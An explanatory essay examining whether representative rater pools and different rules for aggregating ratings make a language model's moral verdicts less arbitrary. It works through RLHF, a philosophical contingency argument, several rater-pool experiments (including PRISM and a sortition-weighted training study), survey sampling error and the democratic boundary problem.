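# Do representative raters and pluralistic aggregation make an AI's moral verdicts less arbitrary?

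## What is the worry about who rates an AI's answers?

A large language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt, based on patterns in a very large body of human writing. Developers usually train it further to make its answers more helpful and less harmful, using people's opinions about which answers are good. These people are called raters, annotators or labelers, and the rater pool is everyone whose ratings, comparisons or votes are used to train or steer a model. The model's answer to a moral question depends partly on what the pool preferred, and a different pool might have preferred something else. The contingency worry is the doubt this raises about the model's moral verdicts. Researchers have proposed recruiting raters who represent a population and combining their judgments in ways that respect disagreement. It is an open question whether these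 remedies remove the dependence or just make the verdicts depend on the choice of population and the method for combining judgments.

### How a rater's preference becomes a model's answer

Suppose a user writes to an AI: "My grandmother has terminal cancer, and my family has decided not to tell her. Should I tell her?" The AI could advise telling her, since it is her life and she may have things to settle. It could also advise going along with the family, since the news would spoil the months she has left. Thoughtful people give both answers, and families disagree about whether the same choice is ordinary kindness or a betrayal.

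Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned the text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and used them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response to a prompt a single score. The language model then produced responses, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model towards high-scoring responses. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treats it as standard, with choices between two responses as the typical data.

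Developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred. If 70% of a pool prefers the advice to tell the grandmother, the fitted gap in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of telling. In a pool where 40% prefers that advice, the gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, so the reward favours silence.

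Training can magnify such gaps a great deal. Developers normally penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, and Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of balancing that penalty against the reward: the trained model's probability of giving a response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours responses with a higher r. If the starting model gives only these two pieces of advice, equally often, and β is 5, the first pool's 70–30 split produces a model that recommends telling the grandmother about 99% of the time. The second pool produces one that recommends it about 12% of the time. Both pools are hypothetical.

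Some developers replace much of the human rating with a constitution, a written list of principles that a language model uses to judge responses. The ratings still depend on particular people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that the designers choose principles specific enough to carry some of their own preferences, and that the model's interpretation of them depends on the text it was originally trained on. If a constitution includes both a patient's right to know, which favours telling the grandmother, and respect for family custom, which favours silence, someone or something has to resolve the conflict. Halpern and colleagues regard writing a constitution as a way of aggregating preferences over principles instead of responses.

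### The worry as an argument

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money, OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons. So on a disputed prompt, the "human preference" in the data could be one person's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and did not claim that the researchers, the contractors or OpenAI's customers were "the right source of preferences".

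With the grandmother as the example, the contingency worry runs as follows:

1. A different rater pool would have led the model to a different verdict on whether to tell her.
2. The developer chose the pool for reasons, such as cost and availability, that have nothing to do with who judges such questions correctly.
3. The people whom the verdict affects never agreed to let this pool, or the company that hired it, settle such questions.
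4. If a verdict depends on a choice that neither tracks the truth nor has the consent of the people affected, then the fact that the model gives it is no reason to believe it or to go along with it.
5. So the fact that the model gives this verdict is no reason to believe it or to go along with it.

Telling the grandmother could still be right, and there could be excellent reasons for it. The conclusion is only that the model's saying so is not an additional reason.

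Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and its truth varies with the prompt. Almost any pool of raters would condemn poisoning the grandmother for her money. OpenAI divided its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group. But all five groups belonged to the same hired team, and only experiments that change the population can show how much a very different pool would matter.

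Premise 2 overstates the case against OpenAI. The company screened applicants for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text, and both have some bearing on moral judgment. But it also screened them for agreement with its own researchers. To that extent, the quality of the pool depended on the researchers' judgment, which is open to the same doubt. Premise 3 is harder to contest factually, and the dispute is over whether consent matters for this sort of advice.

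### Beliefs that depend on upbringing

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a version of this argument about people in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000). He imagined identical twins raised apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, and neither changes their mind. Then each realizes that they would almost certainly have the other's faith if they had grown up in the other's home. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal and kept its egalitarianism, thought this should make it harder for either twin to go on as before. He added that the twin need not exist, because a plausible story about a hypothetical twin is just as troubling. Similarly, the worry about rater pools arises even if nobody trains the second model, as long as it would probably have answered differently.

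Cohen's argument starts from the premise that it is not rational to believe one thing over a rival when you know you lack good reason to. You lack good reason when you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival. Many people can come to see that they hold one belief rather than the other because of their upbringing, not because their grounds are better. The argument concludes that those beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure it was sound. He called it a paradox because he found the premises hard to fault and the conclusion hard to accept.

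Cohen thought the trouble extended beyond religion and politics. He accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by virtue of the meanings of words, and synthetic truths, which do not. He had studied at Oxford, where people accepted it, while philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He had chosen Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. That reason has little to do with the theory of meaning, just as a contractor's hourly rate has little to do with the ethics of deathbeds.

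A belief is not undermined just because it depends on upbringing. Someone raised among flat-earthers would perhaps believe that the earth is flat, but this need not trouble people who believe it is round, because they can point to overwhelming evidence. Cohen's argument applies when believers can find no relevant difference except upbringing between themselves and those who disagree. A developer could answer the worry in the same way, by showing that its raters had better grounds for their view about the grandmother than others would have had. Comparison data are little help because they record which response a rater preferred, but not why.

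Sher (2001), in *But I Could Be Wrong*, argued that moral beliefs are threatened by the combination of two facts, that they depend on a person's background and that other people dispute them. He quoted John Stuart Mill's remark that the causes which made a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Sher conceded that his empirical beliefs also depend on his background, but thoughtful people who have weighed the same evidence dispute few of them. Where they do, as over why poverty passes from parents to children, he thought both sides should be diffident. Moral beliefs are disputed in this way much more often.

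According to DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, Sher thought the challenge came from contingency and disagreement together, while Roger White and Andreas Mogensen thought it came entirely from disagreement. DiPaolo and Simpson think that "you only believe that because you were raised to" is often an accusation of indoctrination, meaning teaching that bypasses a person's critical faculties. They argue that indoctrination in practice mostly instils falsehoods, so evidence that a belief came from indoctrination is a reason to be less confident in it.

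A similar difference exists among the ways of assembling a rater pool. Hiring whoever is available leaves the pool's makeup partly to chance, while hiring people because they agree with the company is deliberate. Coyne reports that OpenAI applied a "soft" rejection to applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Selecting people is different from indoctrinating them, but critics of this practice allege a bias in a known direction, which is a more specific charge than bad luck.

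The remedies are appealing because a developer can hire a second pool of raters, whereas Cohen could not go through childhood again.

### Two versions of the worry

In *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, Robinson distinguishes two ways of handling moral disagreement in the design of AI systems. Political solutions aim for a fair compromise, and epistemic solutions aim for moral truth. The contingency worry also has a political and an epistemic version. The epistemic version, which depends on premise 2, is that the model's verdicts are unlikely to be correct, or at least that nothing in the choice of raters makes them likely to be. The political version, which depends on premise 3, is that nobody gave these raters, or those who hired them, authority over others.

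Resolving one version of the worry may not resolve the other. A panel of the world's best medical ethicists might judge the grandmother's case very well but would have no democratic authority. A national referendum would have some, but could still get the answer wrong. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI. They argue that where moral disagreement is reasonable, none of these methods gives controversial outputs enough epistemic justification or political legitimacy.

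Coyne makes a closely related distinction between raters as evidence and raters as authority. Raters serve as evidence when their judgments matter for what they say and how well it tracks some standard. They have authority when their judgments matter because of who they are, which gives the designers a reason to act on those judgments even when they think them mistaken. Coyne adds a third role, extension, in which raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI described its 2022 work partly as extension. If raters are only an extension of the company, then a rater who departs from the company's view has made an error, and the contingency worry is about the company.

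The epistemic version also assumes that a verdict can be correct or incorrect. If telling the grandmother is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, the developer needs good judges. If the right answer is whatever her community considers proper, the developer needs people who belong to that community or know it well. If reasonable people persistently disagree and neither kind of standard settles the matter, Coyne holds that treating raters as evidence is a mistake. On that view, only the political version has any force.

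A separate doubt about the political version is that a grandchild who dislikes a chatbot's advice can ignore it. Coyne uses "authority" to mean the ability to give other people somewhat binding reasons, even people who disagree, and this does not require commands. A single piece of advice hardly gives anyone such a reason. The complaint applies better to the decision behind the advice, because the developer settles how one model will answer everyone who asks.

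### Two remedies and the choices they require

The first remedy is to recruit a representative sample, one that matches a wider group on stated features such as age and gender. This wider group, the target population, might be US adults or all of humanity. Recruiters can rarely draw from the whole target population, so they use a sampling frame, a list or panel that may leave some of it out. An online panel misses people who do not use the internet, and it probably contains few people as ill as the grandmother. A sample that matches the country on age and gender may still differ from it in religion, or in experience of nursing a dying relative.

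Coyne distinguishes a diverse pool of raters, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which roughly matches the population's proportions. Proportions matter for learning what a community thinks, but range matters more for discovering harms that only some people are in a position to notice. Representation matters most directly in the political version. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has any authority just by being a rater, but thinks that a randomly chosen, representative group might have some, as a kind of "mini-legislature". Even then, the designers would probably have to consent to the group's authority over them.

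The other remedy is to change the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's judgments into one training signal or verdict. Suppose 60 raters out of 100 prefer telling the grandmother. A majority vote records "tell her", just as it would if 95 had preferred it. A rule that keeps the proportion records 60%. Another rule might give some raters more weight, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested for text that disproportionately affects a minority group. Pluralistic alignment is the wider family of proposals for making models reflect many value systems instead of one average. Some of these proposals would have the model present several views, or would train different models for different groups.

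A developer cannot avoid these choices by using the defaults. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, the comparisons estimate the probability that a randomly drawn member of the target population prefers one response to another, so somebody has to specify that population first. They also point out that when raters truly disagree, fitting a single reward model is already a form of aggregation. A company that hires whoever is on a freelance site and runs the usual training code has therefore chosen a frame and a rule. If it then describes the result as what people prefer, it has chosen a population too.

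## Which changes a model more: who rates, or how ratings are combined?

Representative recruitment deals with most of the worry that a model's verdicts are arbitrary if the choice of raters makes most of the difference to the model, but if the aggregation rule does, a developer with a perfect sample still has a large choice to make. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Changing the rule affected their models more than changing the raters' gender did. But some rules gave the models much more training data than others, and the researchers compared the rules only by how toxic the models' answers were.

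### An experiment that varied both

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The responses came from a language model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants scored each response from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. About three people rated each pair, and they gave different scores in 85.3% of cases.

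Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of choosing a higher toxicity score. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberals did, and Black participants saw more than White participants. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by politics or ethnicity.

The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different selections of these ratings. They mostly used Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which skips the reward model and raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

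To test whether it matters who rates, the researchers trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', meaning the judge found about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. All three differences were statistically significant, but none carried over to the other measure. For example, a model trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness was no more or less toxic than one trained on conservatives'.

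To test how ratings are combined, the researchers used everyone's toxicity ratings and changed only the rule for combining them. The table shows how much training changed the models' toxicity. The paper does not give the number of training pairs for each rule, so the middle column is calculated from its other figures.

| Rule | Ratings or labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 ratings | −0.242 |
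| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 labels | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 labels | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 1,761 labels | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | roughly 260 labels | −0.039 |

The 0.035 for gender is a gap between two trained models, so the fair comparison is with the gap between two rules, not with the 0.242 in the first row. Replacing all ratings with a majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the gender gap, and replacing them with full consensus changed it by 0.203, nearly six times the gap. The group effects for politics and ethnicity are larger, but they concern emotional awareness, and the researchers did not test the rules on that.

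Other technical choices also mattered more than gender. Reducing the five-point scale to a choice between toxic and not toxic shrank the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. Training for emotional awareness as well as low toxicity shrank it to 0.159. Keeping both goals but replacing DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an algorithm that has the model write several answers and favours those with above-average rewards, shrank it to 0.020. That last drop, of 0.139, is about four times the gender gap, and it involves neither the raters nor the aggregation rule. A developer's choice of algorithm could therefore affect the model more than recruiting a representative sample and letting its members vote on a rule.

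The group effects may be larger than these figures suggest, because models trained on fewer ratings have less opportunity to diverge. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both sides, so the smaller group limited how many could be used. The study had 138 Black participants, which means at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness on each side. In the gender comparison, each model learned from at most 2,550 ratings, less than half of the full set. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women and the same among men. Demographic labels predict individual judgments weakly, so recruiting raters for their opinions might change a model more than recruiting them by gender.

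The results also don't show what a representative pool would have done. The researchers tried to balance groups rather than match either country's population. About 54% of participants called themselves liberal or rather liberal and 19% conservative or rather conservative. Only 4% were over 60.

### Did preserving disagreement do the work?

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses it. They report that keeping all ratings has a 53% advantage over majority voting (0.242 versus 0.158). But the second row of the table is a problem for this explanation.

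Suppose three people score a response 2, 3 and 5 for toxicity, while three others all score another response 3. After rounding, both responses average 3, so averaging removes the disagreement that keeping all ratings would preserve. If the model had learned from the disagreement itself, averaging should have done much worse than keeping all ratings. It did almost as well, at 0.229 against 0.242, and the researchers describe the two as comparable.

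A simpler explanation is that both rules use every rating. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of three ratings has about 58% of the random error of a single rating. Majority voting often loses this advantage when there are only about three raters and five possible scores. In the example of 2, 3 and 5, no score has a majority, so the rule picks one of the three at random. It also picks at random when a pair has only two raters and they disagree. This probably explains why majority voting, at 0.158, did little better than one random rater, at 0.146. With thirty raters for each response, ties would be rarer and majority voting might do much better.

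The amount of training data also differed, which makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Keeping all ratings gave the models about three times as much training data as reducing each response's ratings to one label. The full-consensus rule discarded every response on which raters disagreed, about 85% of them, which left roughly 260 labels. Its poor result might mean that unanimous judgments are of little use for training, or just that 260 labels are too few. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to train another model on 260 labels drawn at random from the full set.

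The comparison between averaging and majority voting is cleaner because both start from the same number of labels, although they may not have produced the same number of usable training pairs. The gap between them is 0.071, about twice the gender gap. This is still some evidence that the aggregation rule matters more than the raters' gender on this measure. It supports using more of the information in each rating, but it does not show that a model benefits from learning that people disagree.

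Even a model trained on all the ratings learns one pattern of behaviour for everyone, with no record of where raters disagreed. DPO uses the same S-shaped formula as the Bradley–Terry model, so when people disagree about which of two responses is better, their judgments push the model in opposite directions and it settles somewhere in between. A distributional reward model would at least represent the disagreement in its output, by predicting a spread of scores across raters.

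### Less toxic according to whom?

All five rules made the models less toxic, but by different amounts. The contingency worry is that a different rule could change the verdict, and an average toxicity score can hide such a change. Advice to tell the grandmother about her cancer and advice to keep it from her could both be gentle and polite, and a judge would then give both a toxicity score near zero. Changing the rule could therefore reverse the advice without changing the score.

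The researchers also chose how to judge whether one model was better than another. The men and women in this study disagreed about how toxic the same responses were, even though few people would object to reducing abuse. A man who thinks the women's model is too cautious would not accept its lower toxicity score as an improvement. GPT-4o-mini's scores in effect determined whose standard applied, and its own training depended on somebody's preferences. Ali and colleagues checked it against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. That is reasonable evidence that its scores were not random, but agreement with two experts cannot show that it was neutral between the groups in the study.

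### When the raters pick the model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had already examined differences between raters with a much wider range of people and topics. They used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, most of whom then talked to language models from a set of 21. Participants wrote their own prompts, but the researchers asked for some conversations about the participants' values and some about matters that divide their communities, so abortion, religion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict came up often. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Developers have long since replaced these models, which date from 2023, but we can still learn about the people from the results.

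Kirk and colleagues combined the ratings into a ranking of the 21 models. Their main rule starts with one model, repeatedly picks a challenger at random, and moves to the challenger with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the proportion of time the process spends on it in the long run. Under this rule, compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, Mistral 7B seven places higher among participants in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 four places lower among Americans.

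They also tried other rules, such as taking the average score or the average share of wins. The rankings agreed closely, with Kendall correlations between 0.8 and 1.0. A correlation of 0.8 means that two rules order about 90% of the pairs of models the same way. The changes were mostly among models in the middle of the rankings.

So in PRISM the raters appear to have mattered at least as much as the rule, whereas in the toxicity experiment the rule mattered more. The two results are compatible, because Kirk and colleagues' rules all used every available rating, while the full-consensus rule discarded most of the data. The comparison is also rough, because a regional group is much smaller than the whole sample, and small samples produce unstable rankings. Even random samples of 100 people barely distinguished the top ten models. Some of the seven-place moves may therefore reflect group size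 more than regional values.

Not all disagreement between raters is about values, either. Three participants who received the same greeting, with a promise to keep answers short, rated it 24, 100 and 1. That is a wider spread than the 71, 17 and 17 that three participants gave a model for answering "yes" when asked whether God exists, which looks like a religious disagreement. Individual raters are not always consistent either. Kirk and colleagues found that when a participant rated an identical response more than once, the scores typically differed by one point, with an average difference of 5.8. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) picked out 44 cases in the same dataset where the difference was between 15 and 90 points. Those cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common the problem is, but they are another reason to expect a rule that averages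 several ratings to do better than one that relies on a single rating.

### What a representative sample of 100 did better

Kirk and colleagues then asked what happens to everyone else when a small group chooses the model. Ideally, they would have trained a new model on each group's ratings, but that was beyond the scope of the project. Instead, they had each group pick its favourite from the 21 existing models and looked at how other people had rated it.

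The groups came from PRISM's US and British samples, each of about 300 people, which Prolific had matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For each country, the researchers used seven sampling schemes. In four, they drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole sample. In the other three, they drew 100 people from only the men, only the white people, or only those aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model that its members rated highest on average.

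The researchers measured welfare in two ways: the average rating a population gave the chosen model, and how often people had preferred that model to the alternatives when they were shown its answer. They calculated both for the whole sample and separately for non-male participants, non-white participants and people under 45. They repeated the draws many times to see how good or bad each scheme's outcome was likely to be. They counted one scheme as better than another if, for every level of welfare, it was at least as likely to reach that level, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance.

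Representative groups of 100 did better than representative groups of 10, 20 or 50, which were more likely to pick a model that the population disliked. For the American sample as a whole, representative groups of 100 also did better than groups of 100 men. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to choose models that served people outside that part less well. The British results were similar.

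In one exception, from the American sample, 100 white people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than 100 representative people did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. One possible reason is that white people were the majority and shared enough preferences for a group of 100 to identify the majority's favourite more reliably, whereas chance had more effect on the choices of a mixed group of the same size. The result could also be an accident of a small sample. Either way, average welfare is a contestable measure, because a developer could use these figures to defend the all-white panel if they wanted the highest average, but not if they cared most about those who do worst. The case for representation therefore depends partly on how one adds up welfare, which is itself a question about aggregation.

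American participants preferred the most popular model only about 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others. A representative group can find the most popular model, but most of the population would still have preferred a different one.

The researchers acknowledged that their samples matched the census on only three features, and that the experiment could not show why men and women chose different models. The two groups may value different things in an answer, or they may have asked about different subjects, which some models handle better than others. A single, better model might suit both groups, but only if the second explanation is right.

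### Training on a representative panel

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, came closer to the ideal experiment by training models on different selections of PRISM's raters. They used sortition, the lottery with quotas used to choose citizens' assemblies, to select a panel of 145 from the 1,394 people with usable ratings. The panel roughly matched US adults on seven features, including religion, education and marital status. The researchers trained one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's preferences alone and another on everyone's preferences, weighting each rater by their chance of being selected for the panel. For comparison, they trained a third version on all the raters without weights and a fourth on 230 people from PRISM's own representative American sample.

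GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed a constitution of 75 principles, which another project had written with input from about 1,000 Americans. The model trained on the panel beat the model trained on all raters 61.8% of the time and the one trained on PRISM's American sample 57.6% of the time. The model trained with weights beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time.

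Sana and colleagues see this as evidence for representative panels, but the size of the panel's advantage is puzzling. They prove that the weighted method's training objective equals the panel method's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery might have drawn. If representativeness explained the panel's success, the weighted model should have shared most of it. They drew only one panel, so its advantage may have been luck. Only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's American study, yet the panel did better against an American standard than the sample of Americans did.

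The amount of repetition also differed, because every model trained for the same number of steps on a different amount of data. Training went through the panel's 5,737 preference pairs about twenty times on average, compared with about twelve times for the American sample and twice for the full set. The models ranked in the same order. To check whether repetition explained the ranking, Sana and colleagues retrained the panel and American-sample models for fewer steps. The order stayed the same, although the gaps shrank slightly.

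The study reports that the models' ranking held up under six aggregation methods, including the Borda and Copeland rules, which rank options by their results in pairwise comparisons. These methods combined GPT-5.2's rankings of the finished models, not the raters' preferences during training, so the result does not show that the choice of aggregation rule is unimportant.

However, the researchers did change how ratings were combined in one way. In the panel and weighted versions, they divided each rater's influence by the number of comparisons that person supplied, so that people who rated more did not count for more. The unweighted version gave every comparison equal influence. The 52.0% result therefore reflects changes both in which groups count for more and in how much prolific raters count. Together, these changes moved the model only two percentage points from an even split.

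## Representative of whom, and in which respects?

A sample can represent only a particular population, and only in particular respects. A census-matched sample such as PRISM's American one may still contain too few Baptists, and a developer can learn nothing about Mexicans from it. Statisticians have good methods for estimating how far a sample departs from a population, but these methods don't determine which population a developer should choose, and they are of only limited help in choosing which features to match.

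### What each sampling method guarantees

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of US adults would tell the grandmother about her cancer. In a probability sample, everyone in the sampling frame has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If these chances differ, the statistician weights each person sampled by one divided by their chance, so someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance stands for a thousand people. Any single sample can still give the wrong figure, but the errors average roughly zero over all the samples the method might have drawn.

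We can also estimate the likely size of the error. If we draw n people at random and a proportion p of them favour telling her, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and 60% in favour, that is 1.5 percentage points, and about 95% of samples will be within 3 points of the true figure. With 40 people, roughly the number of contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the margin would be 15 points either way, even if OpenAI had drawn them at random from the whole country.

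This partly answers the contingency worry. A second large probability sample would contain different people but give nearly the same answer. Random selection also tends to bring in the right share of religious people, nurses and people who have lost a parent, even if the developer never thought to measure those features.

Quotas guarantee less because they don't require random selection. A recruiter with a quota for women under 30 stops admitting them once there are enough, but those who join a paid online panel may differ from other women their age in how religious they are or how much free time they have. The finished sample matches the population on the quota features, but it matches on other features only by luck or because they are correlated with the quota features. Sortition adds some randomness, but Sana and colleagues could draw only from people who had already volunteered for PRISM.

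Weighting adjusts a sample after recruitment. The usual formula gives each person in a group the weight

w = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the sample).

If women are half the population but a quarter of the sample, each woman counts as 2 people and each man as about 0.67. The weighted sample then has the right share of women, but it may still misrepresent the population's opinions if the women who took part think differently from the women who did not.

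Even a probability sample is subject to two errors that the standard error does not measure. Coverage error occurs when the frame omits part of the population. If an online panel misses 10% of adults, and 60% of the people it covers favour telling the grandmother but only 30% of the others do, the true figure is 57%, but a perfect sample from the panel would give 60%. The error is the share of people missing multiplied by the difference in opinion between the two groups. Non-response error occurs when people in the frame decline to take part. If only 20% of those invited reply, and 60% of them favour telling her compared with 45% of those who don't reply, the survey gives 60% when the frame's true figure is 48%.

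A larger sample is no more representative if it only adds more people of the same kind. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website chose whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed, for example an elderly pedestrian or a child. With that many decisions, random error almost vanishes. But anyone who came across the site could take part, and most users were male, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. The preference for sparing the young was also weaker in a largely Asian and Middle Eastern group of countries than elsewhere, so a worldwide average of the raw decisions would depend partly on where the website had become popular.

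### Repairing an unrepresentative pool

Developers who already have an unbalanced pool may not need to recruit a new one. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts survey weighting to training data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies the annotations of under-represented groups until the proportions match the population's. Suppose nine people label a tweet, six from group A and three from group B, and the two groups are equally common in the population. Each A annotator gets a weight of 0.75 and each B annotator gets 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR keeps one copy of each A annotation and two of each B annotation.

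Eckman and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They used 3,000 real tweets and, for each one, the share of 12 annotators who had called it offensive. They then simulated two types of annotator. Type A was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same amount, which they varied from 5 to 30 percentage points. They generated labels from a representative pool of six As and six Bs, a pool of six As and three Bs, and a pool of nine As and three Bs. They also applied PAIR to the six-and-three pool. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on each set of labels.

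The researchers measured calibration, or how closely a model's predicted probability of offence matched the share of the original annotators who had taken offence. Models trained on the unbalanced pools were less well calibrated, and their calibration worsened as the two types moved further apart. The model trained on the PAIR-adjusted labels did about as well as the one trained on the representative pool. But the pools made little difference when the researchers scored only the models' yes-or-no answers.

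If 70% of the population finds a tweet offensive, including 50% of As and 90% of Bs, a pool of nine As and three Bs gives an average of 60%. This is 10 points too low, but the majority verdict is still "offensive". If the population figure is 55%, with As at 35% and Bs at 75%, the same pool gives 45% and the majority verdict becomes "not offensive". An unbalanced pool is therefore most likely to reverse a verdict when the population is almost evenly divided, as it may well be about the grandmother.

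PAIR did not improve calibration for hate speech across all the tweets. Eckman and colleagues think the likely reasons are that few annotators had called anything hateful and that the simulation handled rare labels badly. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If 10% of the original annotators called a tweet hateful, the simulation should move type A down 20 points and type B up 20. But type A cannot go below zero, so A is at 0%, B is at 30%, and the simulated population averages 15%. The researchers still compared the model's prediction with the original 10%, so a model that learned the population's view correctly would have looked worse than one trained on too many As. Among tweets that divided the original annotators nearly evenly, where this problem does not arise, there were signs that PAIR helped with hate speech too. However, there were only a few hundred of those tweets, and the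 researchers generated each dataset only once, so chance may have affected the results.

In the simulation, annotators differed systematically only by type, and the researchers knew everyone's type and how common each was. A developer would have to find out which characteristics affect the ratings, obtain reliable population figures for them, and trust annotators to report their own characteristics truthfully. Eckman and colleagues point out that annotators sometimes misreport theirs, and that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen characteristics are correlated with the annotations. PAIR also copies existing labels rather than adding new opinions, so if three people from group B happen to be unusual, their labels count twice.

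The formula also requires choosing a population. Religious people make up different shares of US adults, ChatGPT's users and humanity, so their weight would depend on which population is used.

### Why a vote cannot settle who may vote

In political theory, the boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the group that makes a decision. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius mentions a Stockholm referendum on congestion charges in which only city residents could vote, although many people commuted from the suburbs. Stockholm could have held an earlier referendum on whether to include the commuters, but somebody would have had to decide whether commuters could vote in that one, and so on without end. Frederick Whelan, who wrote a pioneering paper on the problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries. A developer that wants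 its raters to decide which population they should represent has the same problem, because it must first choose whom to ask.

Arrhenius (2004) rejects Whelan's conclusion in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. He distinguishes democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of influence. If democracy is only a method, the ideal that justifies it should determine who takes part. If democracy is itself the ideal, Arrhenius thinks the most promising answer is the all-affected principle, which gives influence over a decision to the people whom it relevantly affects. Identifying them requires a theory of people's interests and evidence about the decision's consequences, but not a vote, just as utilitarians do not use the principle of maximising well-being to decide what well-being is. Arrhenius adds that the regress has an obvious end anyway, when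 everybody is included.

This seems to me a good answer to the charge of infinite regress, but it does little to help a developer who consulted the public to avoid imposing its own moral views.

The developer would have to rely on a moral theory before recruiting any raters. Arrhenius thinks that choosing a voting rule, such as simple majority or the Borda count, also requires relying on one.

### Five candidate populations

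A developer can most easily reach its own users, since it has their accounts, and they are the people who read the answers. But the grandmother may never have used a chatbot, and her grandchild's question is about her. Who uses the model also depends on price, marketing, which languages it handles well, and its earlier verdicts. People who find its advice offensive may stop using it, and the remaining users would then approve of it more.

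Citizens of a country are a more stable group, and a census provides the population figures. They also have a recognised right to make some decisions together. Arrhenius tests this kind of boundary with an imaginary referendum on where the US government should explode a nuclear bomb. Fallout from a test over Nevada would harm Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from a test near the border into Mexico. Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border. If only the residents of a state should count in its decisions, nothing about this result is undemocratic. A chatbot's advice is much less dangerous than fallout, but a company that trains one model on Americans' judgments and sells it in Mexico has also left out people affected by the decision.

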